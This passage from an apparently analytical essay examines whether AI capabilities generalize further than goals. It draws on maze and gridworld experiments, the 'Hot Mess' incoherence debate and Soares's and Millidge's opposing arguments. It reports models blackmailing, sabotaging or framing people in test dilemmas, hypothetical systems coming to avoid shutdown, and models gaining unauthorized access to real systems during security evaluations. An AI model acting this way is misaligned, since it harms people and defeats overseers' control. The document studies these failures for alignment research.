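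*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) examined another maze-solving network. Simple classifiers could detect cheese at one particular square almost perfectly from most of the network's layers. This shows that the network contains the information, but the experiments that change the mouse's behaviour are better evidence that a network uses it.

In some mazes, the mouse also reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and in one example it settled towards the bottom right. The 28.6% of runs in which it missed the cheese may therefore include some in which it lost its way, and the published figures don't separate these from runs to the corner.

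### When the agent's own skill causes the shift

Shah and colleagues describe two gridworlds in which the agent changed its own situation by acting competently, so the experimenters didn't have to move anything.

In the first, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed every monster but then kept collecting shields they no longer needed.

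Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps collected shields at about the same rate as a random agent. Agents trained on shorter episodes collected shields at a higher rate, so they were still using their skill to get them. They also collected some apples, though fewer than the agents trained on longer episodes, so their behaviour fell somewhere between the true goal and the proxy.

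In the second gridworld, the agent is rewarded for chopping down trees and never stops learning. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward. As it improved, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

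An unskilled agent would rarely have destroyed all the monsters or cut down all the trees, so in both gridworlds an agent had to be competent to encounter the shift.

Language models can show a similar pattern without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of a dialogue in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher handled one or three unknowns well. With none, it still asked a question, such as what the value of 6 was, before correctly computing 6 + 2.

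### Which changes did the experimenters choose?

Moving a coin doesn't change the game's controls, physics or appearance. A planner's transition model would be as accurate as before, so the simulation lemma would guarantee that the planner stayed competent at whatever goal it had. A reactive policy would also receive mostly familiar inputs. The formal models predict that agents will keep their skills under these conditions, which most of the well-known demonstrations create.

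Two of the agents also faced a change in how their surroundings looked. One was the CoinRun agent. In the slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues use a change in the contrast of the CoinRun images as their example of a capability failure, but they don't report a failure rate. The other was the agent that Shah and colleagues trained to visit coloured spheres.

| Agent | Change after which it stayed skilful | Change after which it lost its skill |
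|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin moves | The contrast changes |
| Visits coloured spheres | The partner takes a wrong order | The view is upside down |

These cases suggest that the type of change matters more than the agent. They don't show how large a change in contrast CoinRun agents can tolerate, or whether an agent under a mild change would stop pursuing the coin before it became unable to get past enemies. Finding out would require varying the contrast gradually and moving the coin at each setting.

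Shah and colleagues required every example to show a model that visibly keeps its capabilities, which excludes incoherent failures. They acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display proxy pursuit, so these provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. The moved coin is still a standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how AI models can become misaligned.

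Still, changes of this kind may be common outside the laboratory. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange its user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when that meant booking restaurants. The pandemic changes where people want to meet but not how to book a table, so the assistant could keep booking restaurants just as competently. They suggest varying features in tests that stayed constant in training, and estimating what fraction of these changes lead to proxy pursuit. Comparing proxy pursuit with incoherent failure would also require counting the changes that make the agent lose its skill.

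### Counting agents that reach neither object

Brown and Young's experiment comes closer to such a count because they also recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps. They tested 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen as a goal.

In their model, each object has a score v, and reaching neither has a score of 0. The probability of reaching neither object is then

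$$P(\text{neither})=\frac{1}{1+e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}}.$$

If both objects score −1, for example, the agent reaches neither in 58% of episodes. The agents' actual scores were negative on average, and Brown and Young report that agents typically don't pursue most objects. This tendency was weaker when the training goals had included a greater variety of colours and shapes. An agent can therefore have consistent preferences between objects and still not pursue most of them.

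An agent that reaches neither object may still be able to navigate. A random walker on an open 8-by-8 grid takes about 160 steps on average to reach a particular square. The mazes' walls change this figure, but an agent wandering at random would still probably find one of two objects within 200 steps. An agent that usually finds neither must be doing something else, such as pacing, getting stuck or avoiding unfamiliar objects. Recording its path would help distinguish these, as would adding its training goal to the same maze. If it ignored both new objects but walked straight to the old one, it could clearly still navigate.

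The two failures can also have the same cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies planning agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that correcting false beliefs about which targets are reachable reduces both failures, because the agent better understands what it can do and is less likely to choose a bad target. In the corridor, a planner that wrongly believed it could walk through the right-hand wall might choose a target beyond it, walk competently to the wall, and keep pushing against it.

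## Do larger models err more consistently or less?

Experiments with games and mazes show how small agents fail, but not whether the kind of failure changes as models grow. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether more capable models will fail by reliably doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They tested language models and small networks they had trained to imitate an optimizer.

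### Splitting an error into bias and variance

When a model attempts a task many times, its average squared error splits into two parts. The squared bias measures how far its average answer is from the correct one. The variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

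If a question has four options, we can write an answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If A is correct and a model picks A nine times out of ten and B once, its average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Each correct answer is at a squared distance of 0.02 from the average and the wrong answer is at 1.62, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18.

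| Answers over many attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 10%, B 90% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Each option 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model that is nearly always right scores higher than the one that guesses at random. Let p be the share of correct answers to a question, and C the probability that two wrong answers to it are the same. It follows from the definitions that

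$$\text{error-incoherence}=\tfrac12\big[1+p-C(1-p)\big].$$

If the model's wrong answer is always the same, C is 1 and the error-incoherence equals p. The same is true of pass/fail tasks. A model that improves on a question can therefore become more "incoherent" while still making the same kind of mistake.

### Imitating an optimizer

In the synthetic experiment, Hägele and colleagues asked whether a model learns the right objective faster or slower than it learns to optimize. They wrote an optimizer that finds the lowest point of

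$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b),$$

where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the minimum and A sets the shape of the surface. The condition number of A is 50, so the surface curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, like a long, narrow valley. The way down generally doesn't point straight at the minimum. The optimizer goes downhill in steps of length 0.005.

The researchers generated 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each from random starting points around the minimum and held back a tenth for checking. They wrote each position and step as a string of digits and signs, then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol. The transformers ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters.

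In the test, each transformer ran for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. It added each predicted step to its current position and used the result as its next input. Its training data contained only positions on the optimizer's paths, so its errors could compound, as in behaviour cloning.

Larger transformers predicted the next symbol better and followed the optimizer's path for longer. Error-incoherence rose during the run at every size, but levelled off sooner in the smaller transformers, which eventually lost the path and stalled. Greater size reduced bias much faster than it reduced variance, so the larger transformers' remaining errors came mostly from variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective before they can pursue it reliably. People who expect capabilities to generalize further than goals worry about the opposite order.

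"Before" refers to size here, because the experiment compares finished networks of different sizes, not stages in the training of one network. Variance also has an unusual meaning, since it can come only from the different starting points. The transformers always chose the most probable symbol, so they would have repeated the same path from the same start.

In a one-dimensional example, the minimum is at 0 and two runs start at 1 and −1. A model that always stops halfway finishes at 0.5 and −0.5. These average to 0, the correct answer, so all of its error is variance, even though it made the same mistake both times. A model that always goes to 0.5 has only bias. Splitting error into bias and variance can therefore distinguish runs that end at the same wrong point from runs that stop short of the right one, but the model may stop short in the same way every time.

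### No proxy to pursue

The synthetic task has only one objective, and nothing in it corresponds to the right end of the corridor. To test for a proxy, the researchers would have had to keep the minimum at a fixed position in training, show the network where it was, and then move it.

When there is no proxy for a model to pursue, bias is weak evidence that it has a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way. A small transformer that ends up in the wrong place has probably failed to compute the steps, and we have no reason to think it was aiming there. One of the paper's authors replied that a lack of ability could itself cause a propensity. That is true of behaviour, but it doesn't show that learning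 to reduce bias from a lack of ability also protects a model from learning a proxy.

In the corridor, error-incoherence matches the two failures poorly. Suppose the coin is on the left and we record only whether the agent reaches it.

| Behaviour with the coin on the left | Reaches the coin | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Walks right to the empty end | Never | 0 |
| Paces back and forth forever | Never | 0 |
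| Steps at random | Half the time | 0.5 |
| Values both ends equally and picks one at random | Half the time | 0.5 |

The proxy pursuer and the pacing agent get the same score. The random walker and a planner that walks purposefully to one end or the other also get the same score as each other. An agent can also vary its steps and still reliably reach the wrong end. For example, with a coin weight of 1 and a constant of 3, the reactive policy steps left 12% of the time but finishes at the right-hand end in 99.75% of runs, so its error-incoherence is 0.0025.

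With the coin on the right, as in training, that same policy almost always succeeds, and its few failures are random slips. Its error-incoherence is above 0.9999 there, but falls to almost 0 when the coin is moved. High error-incoherence in familiar conditions therefore doesn't rule out competent proxy pursuit after a shift.

### Longer reasoning, larger models

In their main language-model tests, Hägele and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. These were frontier reasoning models in summer 2025, but newer ones have since replaced them. The tasks were two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and the broader MMLU), the coding benchmark SWE-bench, and questions about safety-relevant behaviour such as self-preservation. Each model attempted each question or coding task at least 30 times. The worked examples in the prompt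 also varied on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so some of the variance on those benchmarks reflects sensitivity to the prompt.

The most consistent result is that error-incoherence rises as models reason longer or take more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

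A second critic on LessWrong thought that this control wasn't enough, because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can. The pattern might therefore come from the questions rather than the models. Hägele and colleagues also found that error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, which counts against the idea that longer reasoning simply causes incoherence. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that a model is struggling with a question.

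The effect of model size on error consistency depends on how hard the questions are. For Qwen3, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in every group. Variance also fell, but more slowly on harder questions. In the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias, so larger models had higher error-incoherence. They had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest questions.

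Averaging several attempts reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. For the model above that picks A nine times out of ten, averaging eight attempts cuts variance from 0.18 to 0.0225 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.53. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini, but noted that an agent often can't average over actions it can't undo.

### What should count as incoherence?

RobertM mainly objected to the paper's original name for its measure, "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests an agent with no stable aims. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores very high on the measure, but RobertM saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't pursue goals contrary to ours. A broken model that always gives the same output scores as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that the results on size were mixed at best and leaned toward larger models being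 less incoherent. For example, larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of the five groups of MMLU questions.

One author agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They revised the paper's accompanying blog post, which now refers to "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. The post also acknowledges that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals.

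The authors didn't give up the wider argument. One replied that RobertM's high-variance model would be much safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. A commenter supported this by predicting that an agent that keeps its skills but has a fixed wrong goal should fail consistently, because it should repeat the plan that serves that goal best. Another pointed out that the best strategy in many games is random. The prediction is reasonable where one plan is clearly best, but it applies to failures that occur when the goal and its proxy call for different actions, and ordinary benchmark questions don't create that situation.

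A third critic argued that the measure combines three failures that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, never look for information it could easily have found, or take everything into account and still choose wrongly. Only the last resembles pursuing a wrong goal. To tell them apart, the critic proposed repeating the crucial information just before the decision, then prompting the agent to ask for more, and seeing which failures remained. The critic expected lost information to explain most of the rise on long tasks, but hadn't run the tests.

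### Later measurements

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on Hägele and colleagues' raw data. The two findings need not conflict. If a model gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs on a question, raising its accuracy on that question from 70% to 90% raises the chance that two of its answers agree from 0.58 to 0.82. It also raises error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, from 0.7 to 0.9.

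Other studies also report conflicting results on the effect of size, partly because they measure different things. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) rephrased questions for six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones answered more consistently. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much a model's probability for each piece of text differs from a stronger model's. Variance made up 31% of the squared difference at 1.7 billion parameters and 49% at 14 billion, which agrees with Hägele and colleagues' results on hard questions. But Chakrabarti measured variance across positions in a text, not across repeated attempts at a task.

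Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured C directly. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered each problem in five benchmarks eight times with reasoning and eight times without. Reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on GPQA, C rose from 0.65 to 0.77. By the formula above, that change alone would lower error-incoherence from 0.34 to 0.29 on a question the model gets right 20% of the time. If reasoning also raised the success rate to 40%, error-incoherence would rise to 0.47. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about longer reasoning.

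*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) cites a benchmark of agents that use software tools, in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others in 22.5% of model-task pairs. This fits the idea that a model can have the skill to do a task without doing it reliably.

Graham and colleagues also question whether varied answers show incoherence, since a coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations and asked each model every question 20 times. Another language model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues don't take this as proof of coherence, because they designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions.

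Models fine-tuned on narrow data, often to study misalignment, were much less coherent. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. It also lost 16 points on a mathematics benchmark, so reduced ability may explain some of its contradictions. Such models can give misaligned answers without having a stable goal, which makes them poor stand-ins for a competent proxy pursuer. In a small trial with two other models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing innocuous data into the training restored coherence to the level of the original model.

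## How far do the models support the claim that capabilities generalize further than goals?

Soares expects that AI systems will at some point master fields far outside their training, such as bioengineering, and that the alignment their developers had measured will fail at the same time. He imagines a developer, OpenMind, that trains its systems to accept shutdown, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. Its staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system's skills begin to generalize. It still judges situations accurately, as it was trained to, but starts trying to avoid shutdown.

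He compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many starting points, because they learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks. The well leaves open only what the system optimizes for, and no similar well pulls systems towards optimizing for what people want.

The argument depends on what feedback an agent gets, how widely its skills apply, and what its training leaves undetermined.

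### The world corrects beliefs but not goals

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* describes a model that has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with the digit 2. When the model later uses a logarithm to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation fails, so it can trace the error and stop relying on the habit. Another model might learn to be nice but also to make people dependent on it. Nothing in the world shows this model that its second desire is a mistake. It may decide to change its desires, but it will judge them by the desires it already has.

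The error bound for planners shows what this argument needs. If e is the planner's transition error and r its reward error, its loss on the true goal is at most

$$\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2r}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose the planner keeps learning after the shift, so that e shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of its experience, as errors in estimated probabilities usually do, but nothing corrects r. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.05, the bound changes as follows.

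| Experience after the shift | Transition error e | Limit on loss from e | Limit on loss from r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 times as much | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.001 | 0.09 | 1 |

Eventually, almost all of the remaining risk comes from the goal. But this follows from assuming that the agent sees where its actions lead and learns nothing more about the reward. If its designers kept sending correct rewards, r would shrink too. Most of the toy models lack this asymmetry because their agents stop learning at deployment, so false beliefs become as permanent as wrong goals.

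Developers do keep giving feedback to real systems, and some critics of the claim think this feedback corrects goals as effectively as the world corrects beliefs. The claim's defenders reply that human approval is itself a proxy. Raters can be mistaken or deceived, and developers can fix only the problems they notice in the feedback. The critics answer that a reward can teach something useful even if it isn't safe to maximize. Penalizing the lies that developers catch might make a model honest in general, or it might teach the model to lie only when nobody can check. Friedl and colleagues' result about mistaken evaluators supports the defenders, but only for agents that training has made optimal for the feedback they receive.

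### One set of skills can serve many goals

Richens and Everitt's work on causal models is the closest formal counterpart to Soares's attractor well for capabilities. In that work, the knowledge behind robust competence would be just as useful for almost any other goal, so the goal is a free parameter, as Soares says. But the theorems assume an agent that is already competent, so they don't show that training pulls agents into the well.

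*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* suggests why capabilities might generalise further than goals. Almost any task rewards skill, even if the developers have set it up badly. If they meant to train a model on weather data but used Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model would still learn a lot. Cheating a good verification system also takes skill. The corridor is a simple version of this argument. If a faulty sensor rewards the agent for reaching the right-hand end wherever the coin is, the agent learns how its buttons work just as well as it would with a correct sensor, but it learns the wrong goal. The toy models haven't been used to test this at scale, which would mean training an agent on many tasks with faulty rewards and then measuring both its skill and its goal.

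The argument is weaker for agents that don't store their skills separately from their goals. *Orthogonality is expensive* summarizes the point that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy or value estimates directly from rewards, doesn't produce a neatly separated world model, goal and planner. A policy that is optimal for one reward may do very badly under another. The corridor's reactive policy, for example, can be very good at walking right, and so pursue its one proxy competently, without being able to use that skill for anything else. Developers still favour such systems because much of the heavy computation is done in advance.

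### Many goals fit the same training

The toy models support this argument best. The linear planner, Theorem 1 and the random-goal model all show that success in training can leave the goal undetermined.

However, training can leave the dynamics as uncertain as the reward. Suppose the corridor agent always walks from cell 3 to a coin in cell 6. It tries three of the ten combinations of inner cell and button, and sees the reward for entering three of the seven cells. If it learns about each combination and each cell separately, it finishes training without knowing what the other seven combinations do or what reward the other four cells give. To conclude that its goal will fail first, we have to assume that it generalizes better about buttons than about rewards. This is plausible in the corridor, where each button does the same thing in every cell.

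Supporters of the claim argue that simple laws govern how the real world works, while human values are complicated. Opponents reply that an AI system doesn't have to learn values from scratch. If it already understands what people value, alignment only has to make it pursue those values.

The compression model that Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues use lets us quantify this reply. In the earlier example, the true rule took 1,000 bits more to state than the proxy, and it took about 2,100 examples to offset that difference. Pointing to one of a million existing concepts takes only 20 bits. If those are the only extra bits the true rule needs, about 43 examples are enough.

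But a pointer to a proxy is just as short, so if the proxy never fails in training, no number of examples favours the true goal. Short pointers also make it easier to learn the raters' mistakes. Suppose raters reward flattery over honesty in 1% of examples. "Be honest" then needs about 0.08 bits of corrections per example, while "please the rater" needs none. Even if the second rule takes 20 more bits to state, it gives the shorter total description after about 250 examples. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that such errors are normal, because developers never fully know what their training environments reward.

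### The human precedent

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people who understand this still use contraception. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds a contrast between skills and desires. A burst of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but makes them do worse in a maths test, so people learn to stay calm in tests. They don't make a similar effort to realign their sexual desires with reproduction.

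In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. The animals of one generation learn over billions of steps, but everything they learn is lost when they die. Evolution then only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that will later act.

Whether the precedent supports the claim also depends on which goal we attribute to evolution. Modern humans are competent proxy pursuers if the goal was to spread genes, but most people still pursue the goal if it was to eat well, gain status and raise children. None of the toy models has anything like evolution's two layers of learning, so we can't use them to judge how much weight one historical case deserves.

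### What each model assumes and implies

The table shows where the agent's skill and proxy come from in each model, and what the model implies for the two readings of the claim. The conditional reading is that an agent that stays competent under distribution shift may pursue the wrong goal, and the comparative reading is that skill survives wider shifts than the goal does.

| Model | Retained skill assumed? | Proxy derived? | Conditional reading | Comparative reading |
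|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with small transition error | Yes | No | Possible for any goal | Requires larger reward errors |
| Causal-model theorems | Yes | No | Same knowledge serves any goal | No prediction |
| Linear planner | Yes | Yes, from feature sizes and penalties | Supported | True by assumption |
| Linear reactive policy | No | Yes, from the same causes | Supported if one input dominates | Depends on the weights |
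| Near-optimal training return (Theorem 1) | No | No, only allowed | Possible | Either order allowed |
| Randomly drawn goals | Yes | No, the goal is arbitrary | Supported for avoiding shutdown | True by assumption |
| Regret against complexity | No | Yes, if the proxy is simpler | Supported early in training | No prediction |
| Lookup table | No | No | No prediction | Contradicted |
| Compounding imitation errors | No | No | No prediction | Skill can fail with the right goal |
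| Outputs that fade to a constant | No | Only if the constant resembles one | Weakly supported | Mostly contradicted |

Several models support the conditional reading, for different reasons. The comparative reading is true only in models where skill can't fail. In models where skill can fail, either the model doesn't predict whether capabilities or goals generalize further, or the answer depends on details such as the reactive policy's weights.

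The random-goal model also covers another part of Soares's argument, that capable systems will override the restraints their developers trained into them because surviving helps with most goals. But it does so only if we assume that the agent stays skilled and has learned nothing relevant about shutdown.

In the toy models, the agent's goal doesn't change when the coin moves. The planner with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 valued the right end more all along, and the shift only made this visible. The phrase "generalize further" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the agent had the intended goal and then lost it. Some supporters of the claim instead mean that training will produce general skill but never the intended goal.

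### The case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The essay begins with a conjecture, from a paper on training language models with human feedback, that reward models usually generalize better than the policies they train.

Millidge's main reason is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models are often much smaller than the systems they train, sometimes only a single linear layer on top of a large network. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people discuss them constantly. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

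The simulation lemma, which Millidge doesn't mention, lends the argument some support, because it implies that the further ahead an agent plans, the more precisely it has to know the world compared with its goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the possible loss is 90 times the transition error plus 20 times the reward error, so a reward error can be 4.5 times as large as a transition error and add the same amount to the loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multipliers are 9,900 and 200, and the reward error can be about 50 times as large.

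A planner also searches for the plan with the highest predicted score, and its reward model may badly overrate that plan. Millidge accepts that a policy optimizing directly against a reward model can find such flaws, especially if the policy is much more powerful than the reward model. A planner can exploit errors in its transition model in the same way, but the plan's failure then exposes the error. If it exploits an error in its reward model, the plan appears to succeed.

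The small size of reward models is weaker evidence. The corridor planner's reward model has only two weights and is trivial to fit, but it can still give most of the credit to the right-hand end of the corridor. Being easy to train therefore doesn't ensure that a reward model selects the intended feature.

Millidge also suggests that a system unsure of an outcome's value can assume it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious robot did this, but it also avoided unfamiliar things that its designers would like. This caution depends on the system recognizing that it is uncertain, so it would not restrain a system that confidently pursues a proxy.

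The main disagreement is about whether understanding values makes a system act on them. Soares is not reassured by language models answering moral questions well. He points out that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make an enhanced chimp more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness. In a planner, facts about what people want belong to the world model, while the reward model determines what the planner does. A corridor agent could correctly predict that its designers want it to reach the coin and still walk to the right end. The example of children has the same weakness, because an agent pursuing a proxy also knows what it wants. Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in an agent, particularly in the parts that act without planning.

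One of Millidge's reasons is also out of date. AI agents struggled with long tasks in 2024, which Millidge took as evidence that acting is harder than understanding. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search the literature, propose ways to train out unwanted behaviour and test them. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

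The optimists still have a good point that a preference can extend beyond its holder's abilities. People who have no idea how to engineer a plague can firmly oppose doing so. If training makes an AI system share that preference, the preference will apply to things the system can't do yet. The pessimists doubt that it would stay intact as the system develops new ideas and options by itself. The toy models can't settle this because their states and actions are fixed in advance. Shah and colleagues' gridworlds come closest, since the agents' own skill created the new situation.

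### How far do a language model's trained values carry?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. The dilemmas give the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

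Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Rewriting the responses to include more ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this rewritten data lowered it to about 1%.

The researchers then tried quite different training data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, without having to act or use any tools. With 3 million tokens, this data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, which had 85 million, and it did better on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

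Theorem 1 helps explain why the model learned less from the dilemmas, because good behaviour on one set of levels doesn't guarantee it on others. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The theorem doesn't explain why training on advice carried over so well. That depends on inductive bias, and in a language model much of that bias comes from the text it was trained on earlier.

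Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned before, including stories about badly behaved AIs. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This resembles the finding that networks revert to a default on unfamiliar inputs. In Kang and colleagues' image experiments, the default was a constant output, but a language model can fall back on a fictional character that plans and acts competently, so it can lose its trained values without losing its skill.

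Training can also improve the fallback. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but its environments targeted harmlessness, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would last through extensive training on unrelated tasks.

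OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment closer to that case. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the aligned action, and a second copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the misaligned action. A third copy received neither set. They then trained all three in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

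On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the difference between the first two mostly disappeared, and in agentic tasks all three had similar average scores. On one test, the copy trained on misaligned examples behaved better than the one trained on aligned examples. The three did not differ significantly on science questions or competitive programming.

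The documents were not meant to teach science or programming, so the experiment doesn't compare how far a newly trained skill and a newly trained value generalize. The effects of narrow training in chemistry might have faded just as quickly as the values did.

Other results are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues report that their agents' best fixes for ten alignment failures carried over to a held-out benchmark, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

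Narrow training can also change a model's values much more widely than intended. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful or power-seeking answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI tested for this with datasets that two groups published in 2025. Emergent misalignment is a poor example of a model keeping its skills but losing its goal, because Graham and colleagues found such models much less coherent.

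The clearest real cases of retained skill come from security tests. In 2026, Claude models running without their cyber safeguards gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These incidents support the conditional reading, but they provide little evidence of how often skill outlasts values, because a confused model would probably not have broken into anything.

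### Where language models depart from the toy models

As with the corridor agent, more than one goal can satisfy a language model's training, but the two differ in most other respects. A language model starts alignment training with a large stock of concepts and characters, whereas the linear learners start with weights of zero. It can also correct some mistakes during a task without changing its weights, which makes its skills more robust than those of a frozen policy.

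In the toy models, the training reward is the true goal. For language models, the training reward often comes from fallible raters or tests. Competent pursuit of a faulty reward would resemble proxy pursuit, but the failure in the toy models has a different cause.

Theorem 2, which guarantees good behaviour after training against the worst case, also assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. But a language model often has to guess whether a task is a test or real. It may then behave well in one case and badly in the other, or treat a real system as part of an exercise.

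### A test of the comparative reading

A fair test must measure skill and goal separately after each shift. The experimenters would first fix a list of plausible goals, so that they couldn't invent one to fit the behaviour. For each goal, they would divide the agent's regret by a random agent's regret. A score of 0 means the best possible performance, and 1 means the same as chance. The corridor with the coin on the left gives the following scores.

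| Behaviour | Relative regret, coin | Relative regret, right end | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the coin | 0 | 1.5 | Neither |
| Steps towards the coin 62% of the time | 0.6 | 1.3 | Mainly skill |
| Walks to the right end | 1.5 | 0 | Goal |
| Steps at random | 1 | 1 | Skill, with no goal visible |

The true goal is on the list, so the lowest regret on the list can't be higher than the regret on the true goal. If experimenters compared only those two numbers, skill would always appear to last at least as long as the goal. They therefore also need to record which goal fits best. The agent in the second row is clumsy but still heading for the coin, so its goal has outlasted much of its skill. Millidge's argument predicts this outcome, and a test has to be able to detect it.

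The experimenters would then increase the shift in small steps, recording when some other goal starts to fit the agent's behavior better than the true one, and when the agent has high regret even under the best-fitting goal. The comparative reading predicts that the change in goal comes first.

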